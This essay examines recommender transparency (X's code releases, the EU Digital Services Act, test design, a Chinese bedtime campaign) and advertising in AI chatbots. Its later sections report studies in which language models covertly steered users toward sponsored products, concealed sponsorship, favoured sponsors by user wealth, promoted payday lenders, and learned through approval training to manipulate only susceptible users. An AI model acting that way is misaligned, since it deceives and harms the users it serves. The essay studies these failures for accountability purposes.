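An explanation can be true but useless to the user. Mousavi and colleagues found that TikTok's explanations always included some generic reasons, such as a video's popularity in the user's country, from which she learns nothing about herself. It would be more useful to tell her that she had watched four diet videos to the end and would see fewer if she deleted them from her history. Outsiders could test that claim with copied accounts, as Kaplan's team did for other controls.

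Authors need explanations too, since secret demotion is one of their main complaints. In August 2026 X released a tool that shows people any labels on their account or posts that might limit visibility, according to Social Media Today. An author can see that X has applied the label "spam", but not what X counts as spam. A label's name can also mislead. Bekavac and Mayer give an example from Meta's AI agent Muse, whose files somebody posted online. Meta's system told the agent that websites were blocked because of a "safety blocklist", but the list included the New York Times, the BBC and the Associated Press.

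### What X's code has and hasn't revealed

X has disclosed more of its ranking than any other large social network. When it first published code in March 2023, Elon Musk said that anyone interested would be able to "determine, with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users". The release showed how the system fetched and ordered posts, and accompanying documents listed weights. Bekavac and Mayer recount that a reply that would get a reaction from the post's author was given 150 times the weight of a like. The disclosures also showed that X multiplied the scores of paying "verified" authors by four for their followers and by two for everybody else. But X left out the trained models and the data, so nobody could calculate what a particular person would see.

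Published code also goes out of date. Musk said in 2023 that the algorithm would change every 24 to 48 hours, but over the next two and a half years X made only two substantial updates to the public version.

Bekavac and Mayer studied the second of these releases, from September 2025, which contained about 615,000 lines of code. They started from the finished timeline and traced each decision back through the code until they reached either its origin or something X had left out. They found 13 such gaps. For example, the code listed 30 ranking weights but set all of them to zero, and the live system loaded the real values from elsewhere. Readers could learn that X predicted likes, replies and screenshots, but not how much each prediction affected a post's ranking.

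The release also contained old code that could mislead a careless auditor. Bekavac and Mayer found 36 references to settings that X had since removed, all in code from 2023 that the new system no longer used. One reference concerned filters against posts from "competitor" accounts. Someone who only searched the code for that word could have accused X of a practice it had dropped.

The researchers could not determine whether paying still increases reach. The explicit multipliers were gone, but the ranking model still received each author's verification status as an input and could have learned to favour verified authors. They also found that Grok, X's language model, could label posts as politically left, right or neutral. According to a comment in the code, the label doesn't affect recommendations, and nothing in the release contradicts this. However, the system could log how many posts of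 each kind it had shown to each user, and it is unclear from the code where those logs go.

In January 2026 X published the code for a rewritten system. Musk promised to publish it again every four weeks with notes for developers, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* reports that researchers considered the code of little use to anyone trying to understand how X worked in 2026.

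The release of 13 August 2026 was much more informative because it included the working weights and the code that filters posts. It also covered the configuration of the models, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Outsiders could now see changes they previously had to guess at. For instance, *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* notes that X had cut the weight of a reply from 13.5 to 5.

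Weights alone still don't show how much each action typically adds to a post's score. If the average post has a 4% chance of getting a like from a viewer and a 0.4% chance of getting a reply, likes and replies each add 0.02 points under the August weights (0.5 × 0.04 and 5 × 0.004), although the weight for replies is ten times larger. A platform could make its weights much easier to interpret by publishing these average contributions next to them.

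Outsiders also can't tell from reading code whether the company is running it. In July 2026 Musk promised to release all of X's code after a security review, and to invite outsiders to check that the live system matched it, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) (Chinese for "Musk: X fully open source, post recommendation algorithm completely public"). A good check would run the same users and posts through the released code and the live system and compare the scores.

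### What researchers need data for

Bekavac and Mayer suggest using published code to decide what to request, and they propose a request for each of the main mechanisms they could not resolve. For example, a researcher who wants to know whether paying increases a post's reach could ask X to score the same posts twice, once with the author marked as verified and once without.

Language models make stored data more important, because running Grok again on an old post may produce a different label from the one X used. An auditor with access to Grok and its instructions would still need X's record of the original labels to find out why the post disappeared from people's feeds.

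The data that platforms provide can also have gaps. TikTok lets approved researchers request data through an interface, but *TikTok's Research API* (2025) found that the interface never returned advertisements or TikTok's own videos. One missing video, with more than 30 million views, showed the company's chief executive responding to a bill in the American Congress to ban the app. About 1% of creators had no accessible videos. The researchers sent TikTok examples and agreed to a meeting, but the company had still not explained the gaps publicly.

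How much a one per cent gap matters depends on whose videos are missing. Random gaps would hardly affect a study of average videos. But a study of how TikTok campaigned against the ban would miss the most important video, and a researcher who didn't already know about that video would have no reason to suspect it was missing.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

Four articles of the European law bear on disclosure and harm:

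- Article 27 requires platforms to explain in plain language, in their terms and conditions, the main factors that decide what they recommend. It does not require numerical weights.
- Articles 34 and 35 contain the duties, mentioned earlier, to assess and reduce risks. These risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, public debate, elections, public health and children. The Act names the design of recommenders as one source of risk.
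- Article 40 lets regulators demand an explanation of how a recommender works. It also gives vetted researchers access to non-public data they need to study the risks. It doesn't mention source code, but doesn't exclude it either.

A company can satisfy much of this on paper. It can truthfully say that it considers "your likes, your comments and how long you watch" without revealing that one comment outweighs ten likes. It also assesses its own risks, and has an interest in finding that they are small. Bekavac and Mayer cite other researchers' warning that without concrete methods, the process could become "audit-washing".

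Enforcement has been slow. In July 2024 the European Commission issued preliminary findings that X's blue checkmark was deceptive, because it looks like proof of identity but anyone can buy it. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for the checkmark, for faults in its public ad archive, and for failing to give researchers the required access to data. None of these violations concerned how X ranks posts. The 2026 findings against TikTok and Meta do cover recommender design, but they are preliminary. The Commission has also opened a formal investigation into the risks of Grok.

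Bekavac and Mayer argue that several features of X's code raise further questions under the Act. For example, X has kept an internal list of "evergreen" posts since 2023, and the 2025 code contained extra routes for putting such posts into feeds, though these were off by default. If X uses those routes, how it selects evergreen posts is arguably one of the main factors that Article 27 requires it to explain.

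### The "Better Feeds" proposals

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* calls for more disclosure than European law requires. It recommends that platforms publish the data and weights they use in their rankings, and the measures they use to judge whether users benefit in the long term. Several of its 16 contributors, including Stray, Ovadya, Thorburn and Iyer, have designed alternative feeds or worked inside a platform.

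Platforms would also have to publish how they judge the teams that build the ranking. This may be the most useful proposal. Suppose a company publishes a large weight for survey answers but pays its engineers a bonus when people spend more time in the app. The engineers may test dozens of small changes a year and will tend to keep those that increase time spent. The feed could gradually become harder to stop using even if the published weight stayed the same.

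The guide would require platforms to use a default recommender built for long-term benefit. In the United States, where courts have often heard challenges to state laws on social media, this requirement would cover only minors, while elsewhere it would cover everyone. Platforms would also have to offer a choice of recommenders and obey users' stated preferences about what to recommend or block.

The guide would also require platforms to continuously run holdouts lasting at least 12 months, publish the combined results and let an independent auditor check them. Outside the United States, it would have platforms disclose samples of the public posts that spread furthest, the public posts that drew the most engagement, and what people see in a typical session. Platforms would also have to measure and publish harm to groups at particular risk.

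The weak point is that each company would define "long-term value" for itself. A company could choose retention, and so count as a success someone who opens the app every night against their better judgement. Publishing the measure would at least let critics object to it. A regulator could also require at least one measure based on user surveys, such as whether people regret the time they spent.

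### Gaming and trade secrets

Companies object that publishing how a ranking works helps people cheat it. The Knight First Amendment Institute raised this risk after Twitter's first release, and marketers did begin writing guides to getting more reach. X's August weights could prompt the same response. According to Antipov, copying a post's link counts 40 times as much as liking it, so an influencer might ask her followers to copy the link whether or not they mean to share it.

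The objection that disclosure helps people game the system is stronger for some details than for others. Large publishers can already discover what a platform rewards by trying different posts, so secrecy mostly disadvantages people who post less. If people can easily exploit a weight once they know about it, the company should probably use a better signal anyway, such as survey answers.

Publishing exact cut-offs can help people evade them. If a spam filter removes accounts that send more than 50 identical messages an hour, spammers who know the limit can send 50. A platform could publish its ranking weights and its definition of spam, but give the cut-off only to regulators and vetted researchers.

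Trade secrets are a weaker reason for hiding weights than for hiding models. A competitor that knows X gives a reply 5 points still lacks X's users, its records of their behaviour and the models trained on those records. X has now published its working weights, which makes it harder for other companies to argue that publishing theirs would ruin them. Those companies can reasonably object to publishing models that are expensive to train, but they could let researchers test the models on company computers.

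Companies also have a legal reason not to disclose how their systems work. American and European law give platforms some protection from liability for users' posts, but that protection doesn't clearly extend to a platform's own design. If disclosure let researchers trace a harm to, say, a boost for paying accounts, people could use the findings to sue the company. This gives companies a motive to call embarrassing details secret. Outsiders can't judge whether an omission is justified without seeing what the company left out, but a regulator with access to the full system could.

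### How to test a change

A platform learns little about a new feed's effects by comparing people who choose it with people who don't, because people who want a calmer feed may already use the app differently. If the platform instead assigns enough people to the old or new feed at random, the two groups will be nearly alike at the start, so a later difference between them probably comes from the feed.

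The platform then has to wait, because early effects can reverse. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time fell at first but recovered within months, so a two-week test would have shown only the drop. A long holdout also captures the combined effect of many small changes. Each of 40 updates in a year might increase people's irritability by too little for its own test to detect, but comparing users with a group that had received none of the updates could reveal the total.

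People drop out during long tests, which can make a bad feed look good. Suppose 80 of 100 users would rate their experience 7 out of 10 and the other 20 would rate it 2, for an average of 6. If a new feed drives away the unhappy 20 and changes nobody's opinion, a survey of those who remain will give an average of 7. The platform should therefore report how many people left each group and try to survey those who left.

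Tests of a recommendation algorithm can't measure engagement alone. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg wrote that people engage more with posts that nearly break Facebook's rules, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". A test that counted clicks would have favoured those posts. The platform could measure users' sleep and regret, as well as the hours they spend on it, when testing a change meant to reduce compulsive use. If the change is meant to reduce political hostility, it could ask users how they feel about the other party. It should choose the main outcomes in advance, because somebody who checks 40 measures will usually find a couple that improved by chance.

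### How many people a test needs

The effects of feeds on people tend to be small, so tests need a lot of participants. For two groups of equal size, the usual formula is:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 15.68 / d²

Here d is the smallest effect the researchers want to detect, in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when there is no effect. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, so it will detect a real effect of size d four times out of five. The 2 accounts for chance variation in the averages of both groups.

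The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's five feeds reduced affective polarisation by an average of 0.027 standard deviations. Detecting an effect of that size in a simple comparison requires about 21,500 people per group (15.68 / 0.027²). If researchers expect 30% to drop out, they have to recruit about 30,700 per group.

They can use fewer participants by asking everyone the same questions before the test. If people's earlier and later answers have a correlation of 0.8, the earlier answers account for 64% (0.8²) of the variation in the later ones, so the test needs only 36% as many participants.

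| Effect to detect, in standard deviations | People per group | With earlier answers (correlation 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 390 | 140 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 560 |
| 0.05 | 6,270 | 2,260 |
| 0.027 | 21,500 | 7,700 |
| 0.01 | 156,800 | 56,400 |

Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people, so a study of a few hundred users that finds "no significant effect" provides very little evidence about small effects. Studying rare harms takes even more people. If 10 in every 10,000 users experience a serious harm each month and a new ranking would reduce this to 9, a test would need about 1.5 million people per group to detect the improvement reliably.

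University researchers can seldom recruit on that scale, but platforms can. A platform with 45 million users, the threshold for the strictest European rules, could put 1% of them, or 450,000 people, in a holdout. If 5% of those people answered a survey, the 22,500 answers would be just enough to detect an effect of 0.027 without using earlier answers. The company would still have to check that similar kinds of people had answered in both groups.

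### A bedtime campaign that kept people up

Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, report an experiment that shows why long tests matter even for changes that seem obviously good. In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms, with more than 400 million daily users, had 28 celebrities record friendly clips, mostly under 30 seconds long, telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep.

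The platform randomly chose 10% of its users for the campaign, which ran from 29 April to 6 May. When one of them used the app between 1 and 5 a.m., the recommender added a small bonus to the ranking score of these clips until one appeared in that person's feed. The researchers compared 100,000 users from the campaign group with 100,000 others.

People in the campaign group spent 14.75% more time on the app between 1 and 5 a.m. that week, and 2.18% more time overall. Eight weeks later their late-night use was still 3.6% higher. The overall increase shrank to about 1% after the campaign and faded after roughly six weeks.

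Only 18% of the campaign group had a reminder clip in their feed, compared with 2% of the others. If the campaign affected nobody else, the people who saw a clip because of it must have increased their late-night use by about 93%. That would be a very large response to one short video, so something else may have changed too.

Luo and colleagues think the recommender learned from the campaign. Before it, the system seldom showed celebrity videos to some people who would have liked them, so it had little data to correct its estimate of their tastes. The bonus exposed these people to a celebrity video, they watched, and the system updated its estimate. It then recommended more of what celebrity fans tend to watch, and these viewers stayed longer.

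Their best evidence is that the feeds changed after the bonus had ended. Over the next eight weeks, the share of recommendations for games was 3.9% higher than in the comparison group, a rise from about 3.9% of the feed to 4.1%, while the share for books was 2.4% lower. In general, a subject gained more if fans of celebrity videos had already tended to watch it. Time spent on live broadcasts, which the campaign did not affect directly, stayed the same, which makes it less likely that the celebrities had simply made people fonder of the app.

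But the researchers could not look inside the recommender, and other explanations remain possible. People also became more likely to watch whatever the app recommended, across nearly all subjects. Luo and colleagues attribute this to better matching, though they can't rule out a general effect of the celebrities. Someone who stays up later may also see more games because games are popular at night, and comparing whole days can't separate this effect from the recommender's learning. The researchers expected the largest changes among people who had seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates fit that pattern, but the differences between groups could be due to chance.

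The campaign was meant to show people reminders, and it would have passed a test of that alone, because people in the campaign group were eight times as likely to get one. The platform could discover that the campaign had made the problem worse only by measuring late-night use. But nobody measured sleep or asked people whether they were glad to have stayed up.

The researchers suggest that platforms could run similar campaigns to discover tastes their systems have missed. They acknowledge that this conflicts with the campaign's original purpose. A company could get good publicity from a well-being campaign while also benefiting from the extra viewing.

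A platform that wanted the reminders to work could randomly assign users to four groups. Two groups would get reminders and two would not. Within each pair, the recommender would learn from late-night viewing in one group but not in the other. If reminders raised use only when the recommender learned from late-night viewing, the platform could keep them and exclude the responses from training. If they raised use in both cases, it should drop the celebrities.

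### What tests on individual users miss

The true effect of the bedtime campaign may have been larger than the measured one. The platform trains its recommender on everybody's behaviour, so what it learned from the campaign group could also have changed other people's feeds. Videos that became popular in that group could also have risen in everyone else's rankings. Both would have made the groups more alike and hidden part of the campaign's effect. Luo and colleagues think this spillover was limited, because only a tenth of users were in the campaign and it changed about one in 400 of their daily recommendations.

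Leakage is a bigger problem when a new ranking is supposed to change what people write. Suppose a calmer ranking hides 10% of the hostile posts a person would otherwise read. If everybody had it, writers would notice that hostile posts got less attention and would write 20% fewer of them. But in a test on 1% of users, writers have no reason to change, so the test shows people reading 10% fewer hostile posts. After a full launch they would read 28% fewer, because writers would produce 80% as many hostile posts and the ranking would show readers 90% of those.

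Writers could instead learn to disguise their hostility. If they then produced 20% more of it, a full launch would increase the hostility people read by 8%, although the test had suggested a decrease. Even a 12-month holdout wouldn't reveal either result, because both groups read the same writers.

To measure these effects, a platform can randomise whole communities instead of individuals, for example by giving the new ranking to only some regions or groups of friends. People then mostly read writers whose audience has the same ranking. This works best where communities have little contact with each other, such as those that speak different languages.

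Assigning whole communities to one ranking or the other requires a much larger test, because people in the same community resemble each other and each additional person provides less new information. The required sample grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of people in each community and ρ is the share of the variation in the outcome that lies between communities. With communities of 1,000 people and a ρ of 0.01, the factor is about 11. Detecting an effect of 0.027 standard deviations would then take about 236 communities with the new ranking and 236 without it, or 236,000 people per group instead of 21,500.

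Few countries have that many separate communities, so a company may be able to detect only larger effects. It could still learn something by launching a new ranking region by region, in random order. If it also published the launch dates, researchers with access to the data could make the comparison themselves.

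## When a chatbot does the recommending

A chatbot often gives an auditor much less to compare than a feed does. Someone who asks for good running shoes may get one brand and a paragraph of reasons, with no sign of what the system passed over. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) cites figures suggesting that 30% to 45% of American consumers already use generative AI to research and compare products.

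### One answer, with reasons

On a shop's results page, a customer can scroll past the sponsored products. In a conversation, one language model answers her question, picks the product and writes the argument for it, which it can tailor to what she has just said. She may have mentioned her budget, her bad knee and her fear of looking foolish at the gym, details that in a feed would have to be inferred from her clicks.

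Other companies may also learn some of what people tell a chatbot. For *Tracking Conversations*, Jazlan and Vekaria (2026) typed a sensitive question into 20 popular chatbots and recorded the network traffic. Seventeen shared information with at least one third party, and three sent readable snippets of the conversation to Microsoft Clarity, an analytics service.

A chatbot's criteria are also harder to inspect than a feed's. X could publish its weights for likes and replies, but a language model has no such list. A company can change the model's recommendations through training, or by adding a line to the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before the user's first message. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that users cannot check whether someone has tweaked the answers to favour a product.

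Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, sort commercial influence into four tiers, from most to least visible. A chatbot might name a specific shoe, describe running as a sport that needs special shoes, send the user to one shop's checkout, or make expensive equipment seem normal over several years. Companies and researchers have focused mostly on the first tier, where there is a product name to look for.

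### Do people notice?

Salvi and his co-authors had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500, using either a search page or a chatbot. The chatbots ran on five leading models of early 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The software randomly marked a fifth of the books in each set of results as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

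| What people used | Chose a sponsored book | Identified the promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

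The last column gives the average share of a person's guesses that were right, with a zero for anyone who noticed no bias.

Replacing the search page with a chatbot made no significant difference when the descriptions stayed neutral, but instructing the chatbot to persuade made a very large difference. The five models did not differ significantly. Only 22% of people who used the openly persuasive chatbot reported any bias, though those who did usually named the right books.

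The models praised the sponsored books and undersold the rest. On average, they wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about another one, and they often attached caveats to the alternatives. People were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the model used these tactics more, but this is only a correlation, because the researchers didn't control which tactics the models used.

It is less clear that the steering hurt anyone. Participants could swap their book for a dollar, and 30% to 39% kept it in each condition, with no significant differences. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping theirs fell by about five percentage points in the persuasion conditions, but most people who had kept their book still wanted it. However, the sponsored books were a random selection from results that already matched the request, so they were probably about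 as suitable as the others. A real shop might promote whatever earns it the most. The experiment therefore shows that a chatbot can influence people covertly, which is half of the definition of manipulation, but it provides less evidence about the other half, harm to their interests.

### What labels change

The warning and labels lowered the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. The margin of error runs from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of one, so labels may well help a little. The labelled and unlabelled groups also took part two weeks apart. More than half of the people who saw labels still chose a sponsored book. Salvi and his co-authors suggest that a label shows who paid for a product but doesn't help people recognize the chatbot's argument as persuasion. The models sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

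More explicit disclosure has had mixed results. In an experiment with 1,500 people, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) compared a label identifying the chatbot as AI with a disclosure that it was trying to persuade. Disclosing the intent made the chatbot less persuasive. People can't have learned much from the AI label, because 98% of those who saw no label knew they had been talking to a chatbot.

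In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,800 people discussed a personal dispute with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as justified. Some saw a banner warning that the chatbot was sycophantic, and some also read about the harm sycophancy can do. The warnings changed what people thought of the chatbot but not its influence on them. Perhaps people find it easier to resist somebody who wants to change their mind than somebody who agrees with them, but neither experiment tested that.

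Labels are still necessary even if they protect people poorly. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) quotes the US Federal Trade Commission's policy that unidentifiable advertising is deceptive if it misleads consumers into thinking it is independent. A shopper who knows that a recommendation is paid for can at least check another source.

### How little it takes to favour a sponsor

Salvi's chatbots were instructed to persuade, but *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave 23 models a milder instruction. Each model played a flight-booking assistant whose system prompt encouraged it to favour certain airlines but let it decide. It then had to recommend either a sponsored flight or a similar one that cost about half as much.

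Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1 and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. Companies have since released newer models, and the differences between the tested models suggest that each new one needs its own test.

The models' recommendations also depended on the user. On average, they recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of users whose details suggested a privileged background and 49% of disadvantaged ones. The sponsored flights cost more but weren't better, so having more money wasn't a good reason to choose them. Many models also failed to disclose the sponsorship. In a related test, GPT-5.1 didn't disclose it 89% of the time, and Claude 4.5 Opus didn't 98% of the time.

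*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments on twelve models, ten of them open-weight. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time. The most worrying result came when a user was in financial distress and the system prompt told the model to promote payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high interest. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o did so in all 200 trials, and the open-weight models did so in 958 of 1,000. The researchers counted any mention of such loans, including warnings against them, and estimated from 30 replies that this inflated the figure by less than 2%. Thirty replies are too few for such a precise estimate, but the rate would still be very high even if the error were much larger.

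### Training on users' approval

A chatbot could also learn to manipulate people without a sponsor or instructions to do so. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) used reinforcement learning to train language models to win approval, such as a thumbs-up, from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving properly with everyone else.

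An invented example shows why training can favour this. Suppose 70% of users give an honest reply a thumbs-up. Most ordinary users see through a manipulative reply, so only 30% of them give it a thumbs-up, but the 2% of users who are susceptible all do. The table gives the average approval for three ways of behaving.

| Behaviour | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 70% |
| Manipulates everyone | 31.4% |
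| Manipulates only the susceptible 2% | 70.6% |

Training discourages a chatbot from manipulating all its users but slightly rewards it for manipulating a few. The company would barely notice the gain of 0.6 points, and someone reading 100 random conversations would expect to find only two bad ones. Williams and Carroll considered further safety training and a second model to filter out bad replies, but warned that both are less dependable than they seem.

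That was a simulation with 2024 models, but a milder version of the problem soon appeared in a real product. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model flatter its users. The company later said a new training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. It did not report that the model had singled out susceptible people.

Learned manipulation seems to be only part of the danger, because the models in the 2026 experiments had no special training. Salvi's models could persuade people and hide it when asked to, and Wu's adjusted their recommendations to the user's apparent wealth after only a hint. A company can therefore get much of the same behaviour with a one-sentence instruction. Such an instruction is easier to forbid, and easier for an inspector to find, than behaviour learned in training.

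### What the companies sell

None of the companies behind the main assistants is known to sell the kind of persuasion Salvi tested. Qiu and Mei compiled the companies' public statements as of May 2026, and OpenAI has since updated its own.

| Service | Paid placement | What the company says |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Below the answer; in tests, also while an image is being made | Ads carry a label, run on separate systems and don't influence answers |
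| Microsoft Copilot | Below the answer | The whole conversation helps to select the ad, and an "ad voice" explains the connection |
| Google AI Overviews | Above, below and in some countries inside the overview | Ads come from existing search and shopping campaigns, through the usual auction |
| Meta AI | None disclosed in the chat | Conversations may personalise ads on Meta's other services |
| Perplexity | None among related products | An algorithm ranks the products, which Americans can buy directly |
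| Claude | None | No sponsored links, no advertiser influence and no unsolicited product placements |

OpenAI began testing ads in the United States on 9 February 2026. By October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, they were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them. According to Search Engine Journal, Google denied early in the year that it planned to put ads in Gemini, its chatbot, which is separate from the AI Overviews summaries above its search results.

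OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page, gives the most detail. Ads may appear on the free plan and the cheap "Go" plan, but not on more expensive plans or in accounts that seem to belong to people under 18. They can't appear near conversations about health or politics. Advertisers see totals such as views and clicks, not conversations. Users can turn off personalisation, but the system still uses the current conversation to choose ads. People on the free plan can refuse ads if they accept fewer messages and features.

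OpenAI has changed its description of how it orders ads in ChatGPT. *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) said in February that the company would show the most relevant ad first, but the help page now says that the order also depends on advertisers' bids. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, reports that a custom language model interprets what the user wants over several turns and runs the auction. This is consistent with OpenAI's promise that answers are independent of ads, since a different model can write the answers, but it means that a language model now processes people's conversations to choose ads.

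In March OpenAI reported that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust. This is weak evidence that the ads are harmless, because people in Salvi's experiment were more satisfied with every chatbot than with the search page, including the chatbot that secretly steered them.

### Keeping the ad out of the answer

Separating ads from answers is the remedy companies have adopted most widely, and Salvi's results indirectly support it. Sponsored books had little advantage when the chatbot described them neutrally, so most of the influence came from the chatbot's arguments for them. But the neutral chatbot still listed sponsored books first, so the study did not test full separation, which the researchers leave to future work.

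An outside auditor could test the promise by asking ChatGPT the same few hundred shopping questions every week and checking whether a company's products appear in more answers after it starts advertising. The auditor would also need to track similar companies that don't advertise, because the model may change in the meantime.

Some new products make the separation less clear. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test in September 2026 of "Sponsored Agents", which people can talk to after clicking an ad. This is much fairer than a hidden sponsor because the person has chosen to talk to a business and should know who is paying. But Salvi's labelled chatbot, the closest evidence, was still very persuasive.

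Putting ads in a separate slot also can't remove every bias from the answer. The company might favour its own products, or a seller might plant flattering material in the web pages and product descriptions that assistants read. Ordinary accuracy tests may not reveal these biases. In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), a chatbot that included ads in its answers scored only about 2% lower on some benchmarks.

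### Criteria and alternatives

Users can get better recommendations by stating what matters to them. Maier and his co-authors added one short request to the flight question and measured how often the models still recommended the sponsored flight.

| Added request | Ten open models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
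| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

The most effective request asked for a table and also told the model to choose by price. The researchers credit the table, but a request that stated the price rule without a table did nearly as well on the open models, so the rule may account for most of the effect. The experiment did not test a request for a table alone.

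It was also an easy case, because the model had only two flights to compare and only price mattered. A real assistant first has to search for options, and a table can't include a flight that the search left out. Someone choosing a laptop or a therapist would also struggle to state a rule as simple as "the cheapest".

People also have to know to ask. An assistant could make this unnecessary by asking what matters most to them, then showing several options with the same facts about each and explaining how it chose between them. Since Salvi's models undersold the alternatives, giving each option a similar amount of space might also help. These defaults haven't been tested on real shoppers. Maier's team measured what models recommended, not what people bought. The criteria an assistant gives might also be untrue, as were some of TikTok's explanations of why it recommended a video.

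Companies can also change the system prompt. Telling GPT-4o to consider only the customer's interests cut its sponsored recommendations from 45% to 26%, a smaller improvement than any of the users' requests achieved with that model. Better comparisons between payday lenders would do little to help the person in debt. The company has to refuse such sponsors or train the model not to promote them.

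### Changing one detail at a time

An auditor who can't read a model's criteria can still infer some of them by repeating a request with one detail changed. Maier's team did this with GPT-3.5 Turbo, varying the user's wealth and the booking site's commission. Each cell shows how often the model recommended the sponsored flight in 100 trials.

| Commission | User has $500 | $5,000 | $50,000 | $200,000 |
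|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 71% | 78% | 93% |
| 10% | 10% | 70% | 84% | 88% |
| 20% | 10% | 71% | 82% | 90% |

The recommendation depended heavily on wealth and hardly at all on commission. A model's answers vary between runs, so a single pair of replies would have shown very little. Even with 100 trials per condition, a difference of less than about 14 percentage points between two conditions can be due to chance when the rates are near 50%.

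The results also depend on which model grades the replies. Maier's team had three language models classify the same 1,000 replies, and the share counted as recommending the sponsored flight ranged from 47% to 71%. An auditor should use one grader throughout and check a sample by hand.

Outsiders can vary what a user says to a real assistant, but not the commission, which is in the company's instructions or contracts. To vary the commission, they would need a regulator's help or a simulated assistant like the one Maier's team used. *TourMart* (2026) provides a tool for auditing travel assistants for commission steering.

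Auditors have begun to examine ChatGPT's real ads in a similar way. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them* reports that Lurie, Encarnación, Friedler and Metaxa created 91 simulated accounts that differed in income and race, and collected 3,602 ads from more than 127,000 conversations. Accounts with lower incomes were more likely to get ads, whatever their race. The odds fell by 2% for every extra $1,000 of income, so an account with $20,000 more would have odds about a third lower. The cause could be advertisers' targeting choices or OpenAI's own matching. To separate these causes, the auditors could buy ads themselves, leave the targeting open, and see which accounts get them.
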